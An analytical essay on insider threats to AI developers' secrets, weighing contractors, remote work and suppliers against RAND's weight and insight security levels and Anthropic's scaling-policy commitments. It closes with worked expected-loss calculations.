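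Fraud is also a poor guide to theft of AI secrets. A person who processes insurance claims can make money from their access within a week, but someone with a training technique has to find a buyer or start a company. One of the institute's cases is closer to theft of AI secrets. A document imaging company was copying a technology company's trade secrets for a lawsuit, and an overworked employee informally hired a young relative to help. The relative posted the secrets online, at a cost of about $25 million. The technology company did not know the relative had access, just as the developer in the earlier example did not know about Ana's classmate.

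### Why a share of incidents is not a rate

If outsiders commit 20% of insider crimes, the average outsider may be more or less dangerous than the average employee, depending on what share of the people with access are outsiders. The table below uses the institute's 2019 figures, 20% outsiders and 73% employees, with different assumptions about that share.

| Outsiders as a share of people with access | Crimes per outsider compared with crimes per employee |
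|---|---|
| 10% | About 2.5 times as many |
| 20% | About the same |
| 40% | About 0.4 times as many |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the records don't show how many contractors and employees were honest. At an AI developer the proportions could be much more extreme. If 5,000 employees and 50,000 outside raters had access to some part of its work and the crimes divided in the same way, each rater would be about 36 times less likely than an employee to commit one. That difference would mostly reflect how little each rater could reach, so a fair comparison has to match people by access.

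Comparisons of employees and contractors also depend on length of service. Suppose 1,000 employees each work for a year, 1,000 contractors each work for six weeks, and one person in each group steals something. The rate per person is the same, but the contractors' rate per year of access is almost nine times as high (52 ÷ 6). The rate per year is more relevant to a developer deciding how to fill a permanent post, because filling it with six-week contractors would take nearly nine people a year.

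Under-reporting makes it hard to estimate a rate from the Google and OpenAI cases, and it affects these records too. In most places the law does not require companies to report an insider's misconduct. Carnegie Mellon's 2019 figures cover only detected US cases with public information, most of which led to legal action. Security Magazine adds that a company may find it less embarrassing to attribute an incident to a disgruntled employee, and that such cases may be easier to discover because there are often warning signs.

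Unequal reporting can greatly distort contractors' apparent share of thefts. If employees commit 100 thefts and contractors 50, but only 20% of the employees' thefts and 10% of the contractors' are recorded, the records will contain 20 thefts by employees and 5 by contractors. Contractors would appear to commit a fifth of the thefts when they commit a third. Contractors' thefts could easily be recorded less often if clients quietly end contracts, or if suppliers do not tell clients what their workers have done. The bias could also run the other way, since a company may be more willing to sue an outsider than a popular engineer.

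### Verizon's figures on third parties

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a much larger collection of breaches every year. The latest edition, announced in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), uses data from 2025. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

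A third party was involved in 48% of these breaches, up from 30% in the previous edition. The 60% in the title of Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) is the growth between those two figures. The share had already doubled from 15% the year before, as Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported. National Law Review reasonably takes the increase as confirmation that companies need to manage the risks from their suppliers.

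Verizon's third-party figure is a share of all confirmed breaches, not just insider crimes, so it is not evidence that outside workers are disloyal. Verizon's examples of third parties include suppliers, hosting companies and outside IT support, according to Tech.co's *Verizon Study*. An attacker may have exploited one of them without any help from its staff. For instance, there is no sign that any of Mercor's contractors took part in the Mercor breach.

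The 48% figure also can't be used to calculate the extra risk of using a supplier, because almost every company has suppliers and there are hardly any companies without them for comparison. If 99% of companies use outside software and 48% of breaches involve a third party, a company still can't tell how many breaches it would have had if its own programmers, who might have made worse mistakes, had written everything.

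### Security behaviour at home and in the office

Much of the case against remote work rests on opinion. In an OpenVPN survey of 250 IT leaders, cited by ASIS International, more than half thought that remote employees were a greater security risk than people on site. OpenVPN sells software for connecting remote workers securely, so it had an interest in the result. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association, interviewed experts for *Managing Insider Threats in a Remote Work Environment* (2021) and concluded that the pandemic had created technical and psychological problems that raised the risk from insiders. But the pandemic also brought illness, isolation and a hurried move out of the office, so the experts' experience in those years may be a poor guide to the risk from an engineer who chose remote work and has a properly secured laptop.

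*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* cites two more direct figures from elsewhere. One is that 62% of employees said they followed security rules less closely when working remotely. This is more useful than a manager's opinion because each person compared their own behaviour in two places. It still relies on memory and honesty, and "less closely" could mean anything from leaving a screen unlocked while home alone to sending files to a personal account.

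The other figure is that 75% of criminal prosecutions of insiders involved remote workers. Like the contractor figures, it doesn't show whether the group was riskier, because the group's share of the workforce is missing. If 60% of the workforce was remote, remote workers were prosecuted at twice the rate of office staff. If 75% was remote, the rates were equal, and if 85% was, the remote workers' rate was about half that of office staff. The comparison also depends on whether someone who worked at home one day a week counted as remote.

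Some remote workers may well follow the rules more carefully than people in an office, because they know that nobody else is protecting their home network. The 38% who did not report being laxer at home could include such people, or could equally be people who behave the same everywhere. Both the idea that remote workers are more careful and the claim that weaker contact with the office culture makes them careless are conjectures. The 62% who reported being laxer could just as easily be reacting to badly designed tools that are tedious to use at home.

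Developers could learn more by counting near misses, which are far more common than thefts. For example, a company could test for carelessness, though not willingness to steal, by sending a harmless fake phishing email to 2,000 people working at home and 2,000 in the office. If 140 of the first group and 100 of the second entered their passwords, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. Sending the emails to the same hybrid employees on home days and office days would be better, because it would rule out differences between the people who choose remote work and those who don't as an explanation.

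### Insecure work and monitoring

Some critics of the cultural argument think that insecure jobs and intrusive monitoring damage loyalty more than distance does. A data worker may have a contract for a few weeks, not know which company the work is for and have no prospect of a permanent job. That worker has little to lose by breaking a rule, whether at home or in an office.

Moore and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this view, in which people tend to repay good treatment by acting in an organisation's interests and may retaliate when they feel mistreated. The researchers' list of practices that can make employees feel supported includes fair pay, clear explanations of decisions, respectful managers and flexibility about where people work. A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, also lists flexible work as a practice that can reduce disgruntlement. If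 this is right, ordering a remote engineer back to the office might improve supervision but weaken loyalty.

Moore and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on surveillance, restrictions and punishment can alienate staff and make insider threats worse. The people suing Mercor object to its monitoring as well as to the breach, so such resentment exists, but nobody has shown that it led any of them to leak anything. The warning is plausible, but Moore and colleagues did not test monitoring in their survey, so there is less evidence for it than for the link between support and misconduct, which is itself only a correlation.

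Monitoring can also catch people who break rules, so it is more useful to compare kinds of monitoring. Logging which account opened a confidential file intrudes very little on an honest worker, while taking screenshots every few minutes intrudes much more and may capture private messages or medical details. A company could introduce screenshots in randomly chosen teams and measure the violations they uncover and how staff feel about their employer. The results would be more informative if the company kept the same file logs for every team. Otherwise, the teams with screenshots would seem to break more rules simply because they were watched more closely.

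Remote contractors on short contracts should cause more trouble whether the reason is distance or insecure work, so studying only them cannot show which matters more. A better test would compare permanent employees who work remotely with contractors who work in the office. The remote employees should cause more incidents if contact with the culture matters most, and the contractors should cause more if job security and fair treatment do. Developers do not appear to have published such a comparison, though the larger ones probably have enough staff of both kinds to count near misses among people with similar access.

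## What stronger security would demand of staffing

RAND has published two frameworks for protecting AI developers' secrets, one in 2024 for model weights and another in July 2026 for algorithmic insights. Both describe what a developer would probably have to do to keep out increasingly capable attackers. At the lower security levels, staff could work much as they do now. At the highest, people who know the most sensitive techniques would have to give up remote work, accept travel limits, and discuss their research only in approved places. Most of the rules depend on what a person can access, so a developer can apply them without deciding whether contractors are less loyal than employees.

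RAND does not recommend a level in either framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework in their 2026 report conditional. It describes the security a developer would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. The developer has to judge what the insight is worth and who might try to steal it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) lists 38 attack vectors, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre by military force. It sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation.

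| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs; also insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
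| 5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states' top priorities |

Each security level is a set of protections that would probably stop most attackers in the class with the same number. RAND is more cautious about level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 operations. In 2024, it considered level 5 impossible to reach with existing technology.

RAND puts insiders in class 3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though a disgruntled employee has far less money than a gang. A developer at level 2 has therefore not yet planned for theft by its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Nor has it planned for a contractor who takes a job in order to steal.

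The 2026 framework uses the same five classes and has 44 vectors in nine categories. By the framework's count, 38 carry over from the earlier work and six are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or showing it. The new vectors include knowledge that former employees take with them, questions that coax a secret out of someone in conversation, and a glance at a stranger's screen.

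The insight levels add to the weight levels rather than replace them, partly because someone who has a model's weights can learn some of the techniques behind it. A developer can still choose different levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that wants level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

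### How the 2026 study consulted experts

The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed in their own time. Two weeks beforehand, participants received worksheets asking them to judge how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker and how well security measures would work. The researchers combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, and compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked for comments on a draft.

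The experts' ratings reflect how easily even class 1 attackers can exploit a defender's mistakes. For example, if a company forgets to close a former employee's account, an attacker can use it without having to break in. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder for the first two classes because it requires access to a factory or a shipment.

Staff can also give away an insight without realising it is secret, or leave it in view. The report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which friendly hackers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. The companies were not necessarily AI developers, and "sensitive information" covers much more than research secrets, but the result supports the experts' view that an attacker often needs little skill.

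The ratings are hard to check. A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish an attack that barely works from one that works every time. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but they are not there. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research and only one in supply-chain attacks, while many specialised in security. The panel therefore probably knew more about preventing leaks than about how the restrictions would affect research.

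### What changes at each level

The table summarises the rules for insights, and each level keeps the rules of the levels before it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote few rules specifically for contractors, so most of the contractor row follows from their other rules.

| | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Possible from home, with encrypted devices and connections | Possible, but only on company-managed machines | Only from a few approved, fixed offices | None on protected insights |
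| Personal devices | Company management software on any device that opens sensitive material | None for AI research, even through remote access | None inside secure areas | As at level 4 |
| Contractors | Formal exit procedure, as for employees | No work on sensitive material from their own computers | Work in approved offices | The same clearance as employees |
| Suppliers and software | Secure connections to outside cloud services | Review of each outside software component; frozen versions | No cloud-based AI coding assistants; independent hardware checks | Different suppliers for different compartments |
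| Vetting and monitoring | Confidentiality agreements; security training | Background screening for relevant roles; alerts for unusual behaviour; spot checks | Disclosure of risky relationships; checks on travel, meetings and messages | Government clearance or an equivalent |
| Travel | No special rule | No special rule | Advance approval | Possible bans on some destinations |
| Conversation | Only with teams that need the information | Codewords; cleaned-up summaries for other teams | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive talks; review of papers and posts | Only in approved secure areas |

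Level 2 is mostly good practice that many companies already follow. For weights, RAND would also ban personal use of work devices, ban connections over unprotected Wi-Fi, and have the security team review every new supplier. The exit procedure for insights covers contractors as well as employees. The company promptly closes a departing worker's accounts, recovers its devices, and gets confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any data. In the earlier example of a subcontracting chain, the developer would have broken this rule, because Ana's login stayed open until two other firms had passed on the news that she had quit.

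Level 3 would make much freelance data work difficult. Someone who rates answers on a family computer could not open a grading guide that the developer had classed as a sensitive insight. The developer could send the worker a managed laptop or bring the work into an office. It could also decide that the guide was not sensitive, which would be tempting because it would cost the least.

RAND's supplier rule for weights also becomes much stricter at level 3, where any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the developer's own. A developer could not claim level 3 if a data supplier left the developer's sensitive training instructions open to anyone with the link, as Scale AI did with some clients' instructions. The rule also covers software suppliers. The 2026 framework adds that a developer should freeze the version of each outside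 component until someone has reviewed the next one. This would have kept out the tampered versions of LiteLLM unless the reviewer had approved them during the short time they were online.

RAND's 2024 framework also limits how many people can work with the weights. At level 3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could copy them. The framework also calls for companies to check every employee's background and to repeat an extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems.

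At level 4, RAND would never give third parties access to the weights. Taken literally, this rules out the white-box access that Hurel and colleagues describe for outside testers, who sometimes need to see inside a model to judge whether it is safe. RAND also suspected that no standard cloud service could meet its level 4 storage rules, although a specially arranged one might. Developers that wanted this level of security would have to bring some outsourced work in-house or arrange it very differently.

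Level 4 also covers employees' private lives. Under the insight framework, staff with the most sensitive access would tell a security team about relationships that someone could use to pressure them. The company would compare building records, trips, unusual meetings and the content of messages to look for changes in behaviour. Employees in powerful roles would have to take holidays, so that whoever replaced them might notice misuse. Moore and colleagues' warning that heavy surveillance can alienate staff seems especially relevant here. Neither framework includes a test of whether the monitoring catches more people than it antagonises.

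At level 5, only people cleared by one country's government would have access to some insights, and the company would not routinely share them with foreign-national staff. The company might also require employees to live on site. Even a careful and loyal contractor working remotely from abroad could not take part in this work.

### Why insights restrict daily work more than weights

Most researchers can use a model without reading its weights, so a developer can keep the weights on a few servers and control what data leaves them. RAND's example for level 3 is a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years (1 billion kilobytes ÷ 400 ÷ 8,760 hours). Thieves might accept a less precise copy a quarter of that size, which would still take about 71 years.

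The same limit does almost nothing to protect an insight. A ten-page description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes of plain text, which could leave the server in under five minutes. A researcher who has read it can also describe it from memory outside work.

Weights and insights also differ in location. RAND could write its 2024 rules around five places where a developer uses weights, such as the computers that train a model and those that run it for the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped that approach because the same insight may be in many places at once, so their rules have to cover people's conversations, screens, notebooks and trips.

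The two frameworks lead to quite different rules on remote work. RAND's weight framework sets conditions for it at level 2 but never bans it for everyone. At level 5, people who work directly with the weights would mostly have to do so in person, while a colleague who never works with them could work from home. Under the insight framework, that colleague would also have to work in a secure building if they knew a protected technique.

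### One researcher's request at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an imaginary developer where one team has invented a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of training data.

If the company has no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, she reads it in a company repository that logs her access but is open to every employee. At level 2, she asks her manager, who passes the question to the other team's leader. The leader sends a summary that answers it without revealing the recipe.

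At level 3, each team's secrets have a codeword, and someone with clearance has to authorise the summary before it moves between the teams. Software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people have to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark so the company can trace it if it leaks, and her computer restricts what she can do with any document based on it.

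At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators who cannot see the technical details pass on her request. Two researchers prepare the summary in a secure building, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

Chen learns roughly the same thing at level 2 and every level above it, so asking teams to share summaries, which takes little effort, reduces what she knows the most. Higher levels mainly protect against people who ignore the rules or attackers who take over their accounts. A company worried only about indiscreet employees might get much of the benefit at level 2, but one worried about spies could not rely on a team leader's judgement.

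The example also assumes that Chen knows what to ask and that a summary is enough. In real research, she might need several attempts to find the right question. If each answer took one working day at level 2 and five at level 5, ten rounds of questions would take two weeks at level 2 and ten weeks at level 5. She might also never learn about a detail in the recipe that would have changed her work. OpenAI's restrictions on discussing its Strawberry project, which worked somewhat like the compartments at level 3, reportedly caused similar difficulties.

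### What the experts disputed and what it would cost

In both studies, experts broadly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Those consulted for the 2026 report agreed that insights should be compartmentalized and that insiders are a primary risk. Experts with a traditional cybersecurity background questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against foreign states.

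Experts who wanted strict security largely accepted that it would reduce productivity, and those who emphasised the lost productivity largely accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the disruption. Better estimates of the threat would help, but a company would still have to decide how much slower it was willing to work.

Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some believed level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The measures at levels 4 and 5 are therefore rough compromises between very different opinions, and a developer that adopted all of them would still not know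 whether they were enough.

Neither report estimates the total expense or the research time lost, but RAND does give sizes for the security team. At level 3, the team would have at least 24 people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company of 2,000 would need at least 100.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that staff would notice the constraints at level 3 and that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. They consider level 5's ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas. The company would also have to follow its rules during a serious breakdown, even if breaking them would be the quickest way to restore its systems.

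Some measures could take years to put in place. A company that discovers a spy cannot build a shielded facility or clear hundreds of employees within a week, and it may need the government's help with both. The authors therefore suggest that developers that might need level 3 or higher within several years start preparing their buildings, staff screening and supplier checks now. This preparation would cost money even if the threat never came, but the company could wait to impose the daily restrictions until it needed them.

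Even supporters of very strong security doubt that AI companies can copy government methods. One of them, Thiergart, co-leads a group of about 40 people who want US developers to have the option of level 5 security within three years. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearances are too slow for the industry and that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart added that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Many technical staff at US developers are also not US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would exclude people the companies cannot easily replace.

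In the same talk, given in May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3 for their weights. A few might have begun on level 4, and some were much further behind. Developers may have improved since. If the estimate was right, many were only beginning to meet the level at which RAND expects a company to withstand theft by an insider.

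### What Anthropic has promised in writing

Several developers have published voluntary policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In 2024, RAND cited early versions from Anthropic and OpenAI and observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This version, 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the policy's sets of protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, and its numbers do not match those on RAND's scale.

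The change was in a footnote. According to Anthropic, the standard previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A state-compromised insider is someone a government has, for example, recruited, threatened or planted.

| | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated insider working for a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
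| Unsophisticated insider working for a state | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Sophisticated insider acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Unsophisticated insider acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Not explicitly excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it left only one of the four groups clearly within the standard. Linwei Ding, whose theft from Google struck a judge as disorganised, might have belonged to that group. Even a clumsy North Korean worker hired under a false name might not belong to it, because the worker's government could demand whatever they had copied.

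The revised standard also covered fewer insiders than RAND's level 3. RAND's third class of attacker includes a senior member of the research team who decides to steal, and such a person could well count as sophisticated. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still have a gap that RAND would expect it to close at level 3. The footnote limited only what Anthropic promised, so the company may still have used protections that worked against skilled insiders.

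Anthropic's note on the change does not mention suppliers. If "insider" includes anyone with authorised access, as in CISA's definition, the exclusion might also have applied to a skilled thief at a data supplier or cloud company. But the essay that criticised Anthropic's security argued that the company's commitments also cover espionage by its cloud providers. The two readings conflict over a cloud company's engineer who steals on the employer's behalf. Anthropic could resolve this by stating whether it counts suppliers' staff as insiders.

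Quoting the May 2025 footnote as Anthropic's current position on insiders would be a mistake, because the policy has changed considerably since then. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February, describing the policy as a voluntary framework and promising more transparency and accountability in its decisions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix contains notes on the safety levels.

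The newer policy also provides for external review of the risk reports and sets rules for choosing the reviewers and for their access. Reviewers could check whether Anthropic has planned for a bribed contractor or a careless supplier. To do that well, they would need to see confidential details of its security, which Anthropic would have to protect when sharing them.

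## How organisations weigh security against flexibility

AI developers use outside and remote workers to find rare skills quickly, pay only for the hours they need and keep people who might otherwise leave. Strict security means giving up some of these benefits. The size of the benefits is fairly well documented, but nobody knows how likely a given worker is to leak something.

### What outside staff provide

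Specialists' time is expensive, but AI developers often need very little of it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physics experts $170 and software engineers up to $120.

A developer might want 100 hours of work from each of 50 kinds of specialist. At $170 an hour, the specialists would earn $850,000 in total. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子, so a supplier with similar prices would charge about $1.3 million. Employing all 50 people full time at the same rate would cost $17 million a year (50 × 2,000 hours × $170), though many would accept a lower rate for a permanent job. Either way, 50 specialists would have access, but the employees would have it for much longer.

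Most data work pays less than these rates. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a page on the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. About 96% of the jobs were remote, so a developer that insisted on office work would lose access to nearly the whole market. Rates also vary a lot between suppliers. For work in law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, though part of that gap probably comes from differences between the jobs.

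Suppliers can also expand very fast. *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day*, by two Mercor staff (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), reports that the company's weekly payments to contractors grew from $200,000 to more than $14 million, and that its procedures and controls had fallen behind its growth. This may refer more to payment controls than to security, but a company that adds thousands of people in a few months has little time to decide what each of them should have access to.

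The same figures suggest that most of Mercor's contractors work part time. Dividing $14 million among the 30,000 people active each week gives about $470 each, or nine hours' work at $50 an hour. About 7,000 people working 40 hours a week could work the same total hours, so part-time work may give access to four times as many people as those hours require. But 7,000 people could not cover as many professions. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says that Mercor's network contains more than five million experts, which is how it can find someone with unusual expertise at short notice.

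### xAI's directly employed annotators

xAI built a large team of its own to train its chatbot, Grok. It called these workers AI tutors, and by September 2025 it had about 1,500 of them, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. On a Friday night that month it dismissed at least 500 by email, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reported, citing Business Insider.

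xAI told them that they would lose access to its systems immediately, but that it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November (Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025)). Direct employment made the first part simple. xAI knew who the workers were and could close their accounts itself, without waiting for a supplier. Continued pay, for up to 11 weeks, may also have given some of them less reason to retaliate. But 500 people who knew something about how xAI trained Grok were now looking for work, and some had probably learned things that competitors would like to know.

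The dismissed workers were mostly generalists. xAI said at the time that it would increase its team of specialists tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. It soon stopped needing most of the people it had hired for general work, although the amount of that work had made it seem the best case for permanent jobs. A developer that used a supplier could have ended the contract and left the supplier to find the workers other work.

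Hiring specialists directly turned out to be difficult too. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* reported that a team of hundreds of experts was getting a new head. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* reports that xAI had paused hiring of tutors and that its human resources department was struggling with the number of applicants. That workload makes it harder for the department to notice an applicant using someone else's identity.

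xAI had also outsourced some of its training work to Scale AI, and some of its projects were among those in Scale's openly readable documents.

### Two days a week at home

The best evidence on hybrid work comes from a randomised trial at Trip.com, a Chinese online travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) studied 1,612 of the company's engineering, marketing and finance staff from August 2021 to January 2022. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came to the office every day.

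During those six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group, a reduction of one third. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.07 to 4.72 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Women in the hybrid group quit at less than half the rate of women in the office group, but the quit rate for managers was no lower. Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024) reports that Trip.com estimated that lower turnover saved it millions of dollars.

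Hybrid work made no detectable difference to performance reviews or promotions over the following two years, or to the amount of code that 653 computer engineers wrote. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

The Trip.com trial of hybrid work did not measure leaks. Lower turnover helps security, though, because everyone who quits takes knowledge out of the company and their replacement needs checking. If a developer with 2,000 staff ended hybrid work and the effect was the same size as at Trip.com, about 48 more people would leave every six months (2,000 × 0.024), and some would join competitors. The developer would have to weigh that risk against the security gained by keeping laptops and work conversations out of people's homes two days a week.

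The result may not carry over to AI researchers, whose job prospects differ from those of travel company staff, and it does not apply to fully remote workers. Hybrid work avoids much of the fraud that North Korean workers have used to get remote jobs, because it is hard for someone on another continent to pose as an employee who is in the office three days a week.

### Sitting near colleagues

Engineers may also learn less when they work apart. In the working paper *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed, engineers whose whole team had sat together lost more contact than those on split teams. The researchers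 compared how the two groups' work changed.

Their data for this period covered 1,055 engineers and 174,014 code review comments. Sitting near teammates increased the comments an engineer received by 18.3%, and young and newly hired engineers gained the most. Even short distances mattered, as teams split between the two buildings exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. Having just one teammate in another building was associated with 14.5% less feedback between colleagues who still sat together, apparently because the whole team then met by video.

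When the company later required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates worked on the same site became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates. This was a large improvement, since about 3.5% of programs had such a bug. But engineers who sat with their teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs a month, mainly because experienced engineers wrote less.

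Before the pandemic, where a team sat often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby. This is close to chance, although the company did not assign teams at random. The later comparison is weaker because the engineers with distant teammates tended to be older and more experienced. Emanuel and colleagues adjusted for age and experience and, as they expected, found no difference between the groups while the offices were shut.

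Trip.com's engineers wrote as much code on a hybrid schedule as colleagues who worked in the office full-time, but the hybrid workers all had the same three office days. One retailer let people choose their days, and even engineers whose whole team was based at one site were with only 27% of their teammates on an average day. A developer that allows hybrid work could therefore set the same office days for everyone and hold its most sensitive discussions only on those days.

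In the study, the extra feedback came entirely from an engineer's own team, so compartmentalisation should not reduce it if the whole team moves into a secure building. Moving only the members with clearance would split the team, and at the retailer a ten-minute walk between teammates was enough to lose the extra feedback.

Better training also had a drawback for the employer. While the offices were closed, competitors hired away 1.2% of engineers per month from teams that had sat together, compared with 0.9% from split teams. At an AI developer, the engineers who learned most from their colleagues would presumably also take the most valuable knowledge with them if they left.

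### A worked example

Whether a developer should prefer a few trusted people to many outsiders depends on how much each person sees. Suppose it can give some work to either 200 employees who each see all its secrets or 2,000 contractors who each see one twentieth of them. Suppose also that each person independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year.

The chance of at least one leak is 18% (1 − 0.999^200) with the employees and 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000) with the contractors. A developer that looked only at these two numbers would choose the employees.

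The developer's expected loss is half as large with the 2,000 contractors as with the 200 employees, even though the contractors cause more leaks. The employees cause an average of 0.2 leaks a year, and each leak exposes all the secrets, so the expected yearly loss is 20% of the secrets' value. The contractors cause an average of two leaks a year, but each exposes only a twentieth of the secrets, so the expected yearly loss is 10%.

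Public records of insider crimes do not show the chance of a leak, but the two groups would rank the same whether it was 0.01% or 1%, provided it was equal for both. The calculation also assumes that the twenty parts are equally valuable, that a leak exposes everything the person could see, and that losses add up even when two people leak the same secret. The last assumption slightly exaggerates both losses, since a secret can be lost only once. Correcting for it gives 0.18 for the employees and 0.095 for the contractors.

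Other changes matter more:

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss, as a share of the secrets' value |
|---|---|
| 200 employees see everything | 0.20 |
| 2,000 contractors each see one twentieth | 0.10 |
| The same, but contractors are twice as likely as employees to leak | 0.20 |
| The same contractors at the original rate, but their supplier stores all twenty parts and has a 5% chance of losing everything | 0.15 |
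| The same contractors at the original rate, but all of them know one insight worth 90% of the total | About 0.79 |

The last row is the most worrying because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, some insights can be passed on in a few lines of code. Most of the value might lie in a single method of scoring answers. If only the 100 contractors who work on one part know the method, the expected loss is still 0.1, because the other parts are worth very little. But if every contractor needs the method to do the job, there is an 86% chance that a leak will destroy nearly all the value.

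Using contractors becomes the worse choice once about 210 of them know the method (0.001 × 0.9 × 210, plus 0.01 for everything else, is about 0.2). Before dividing up a project, a developer should therefore ask whether the instructions for each part would reveal the idea behind the whole project.

### Comparing the options

Refusing outside help would protect a method that every worker has to know. It makes less sense for tasks that can be done separately, such as writing chemistry questions, because employees would do the work instead, and many of them have access to far more than a contractor would. It would also rule out independent testing, which a developer's own staff cannot provide.

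Dividing the work is easy when the tasks are already separate, but a developer that divides it among contractors may still leave one supplier with all the parts. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to combine them. Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI developers and other businesses, and Foody writes that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other". That may be true of general skills, such as how to run an evaluation. A client would want the contract to specify which lessons count as general. It could also use several suppliers, if it can check each one's security.

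Extra vetting is worth paying for only up to a point, which the example can help to estimate. Suppose a third of leaks are deliberate, and better checks would exclude half of the people responsible. Leaks would fall by a sixth, and the contractors' expected loss would fall from 0.1 to about 0.083. If the secrets were worth $60 million, the developer would save $1 million a year, so it could pay up to $500 to check each of the 2,000 contractors. If they were worth $6 million, it should pay no more than $50 each. Vetting would not prevent the other two thirds of leaks, which are caused by careless people and stolen passwords.

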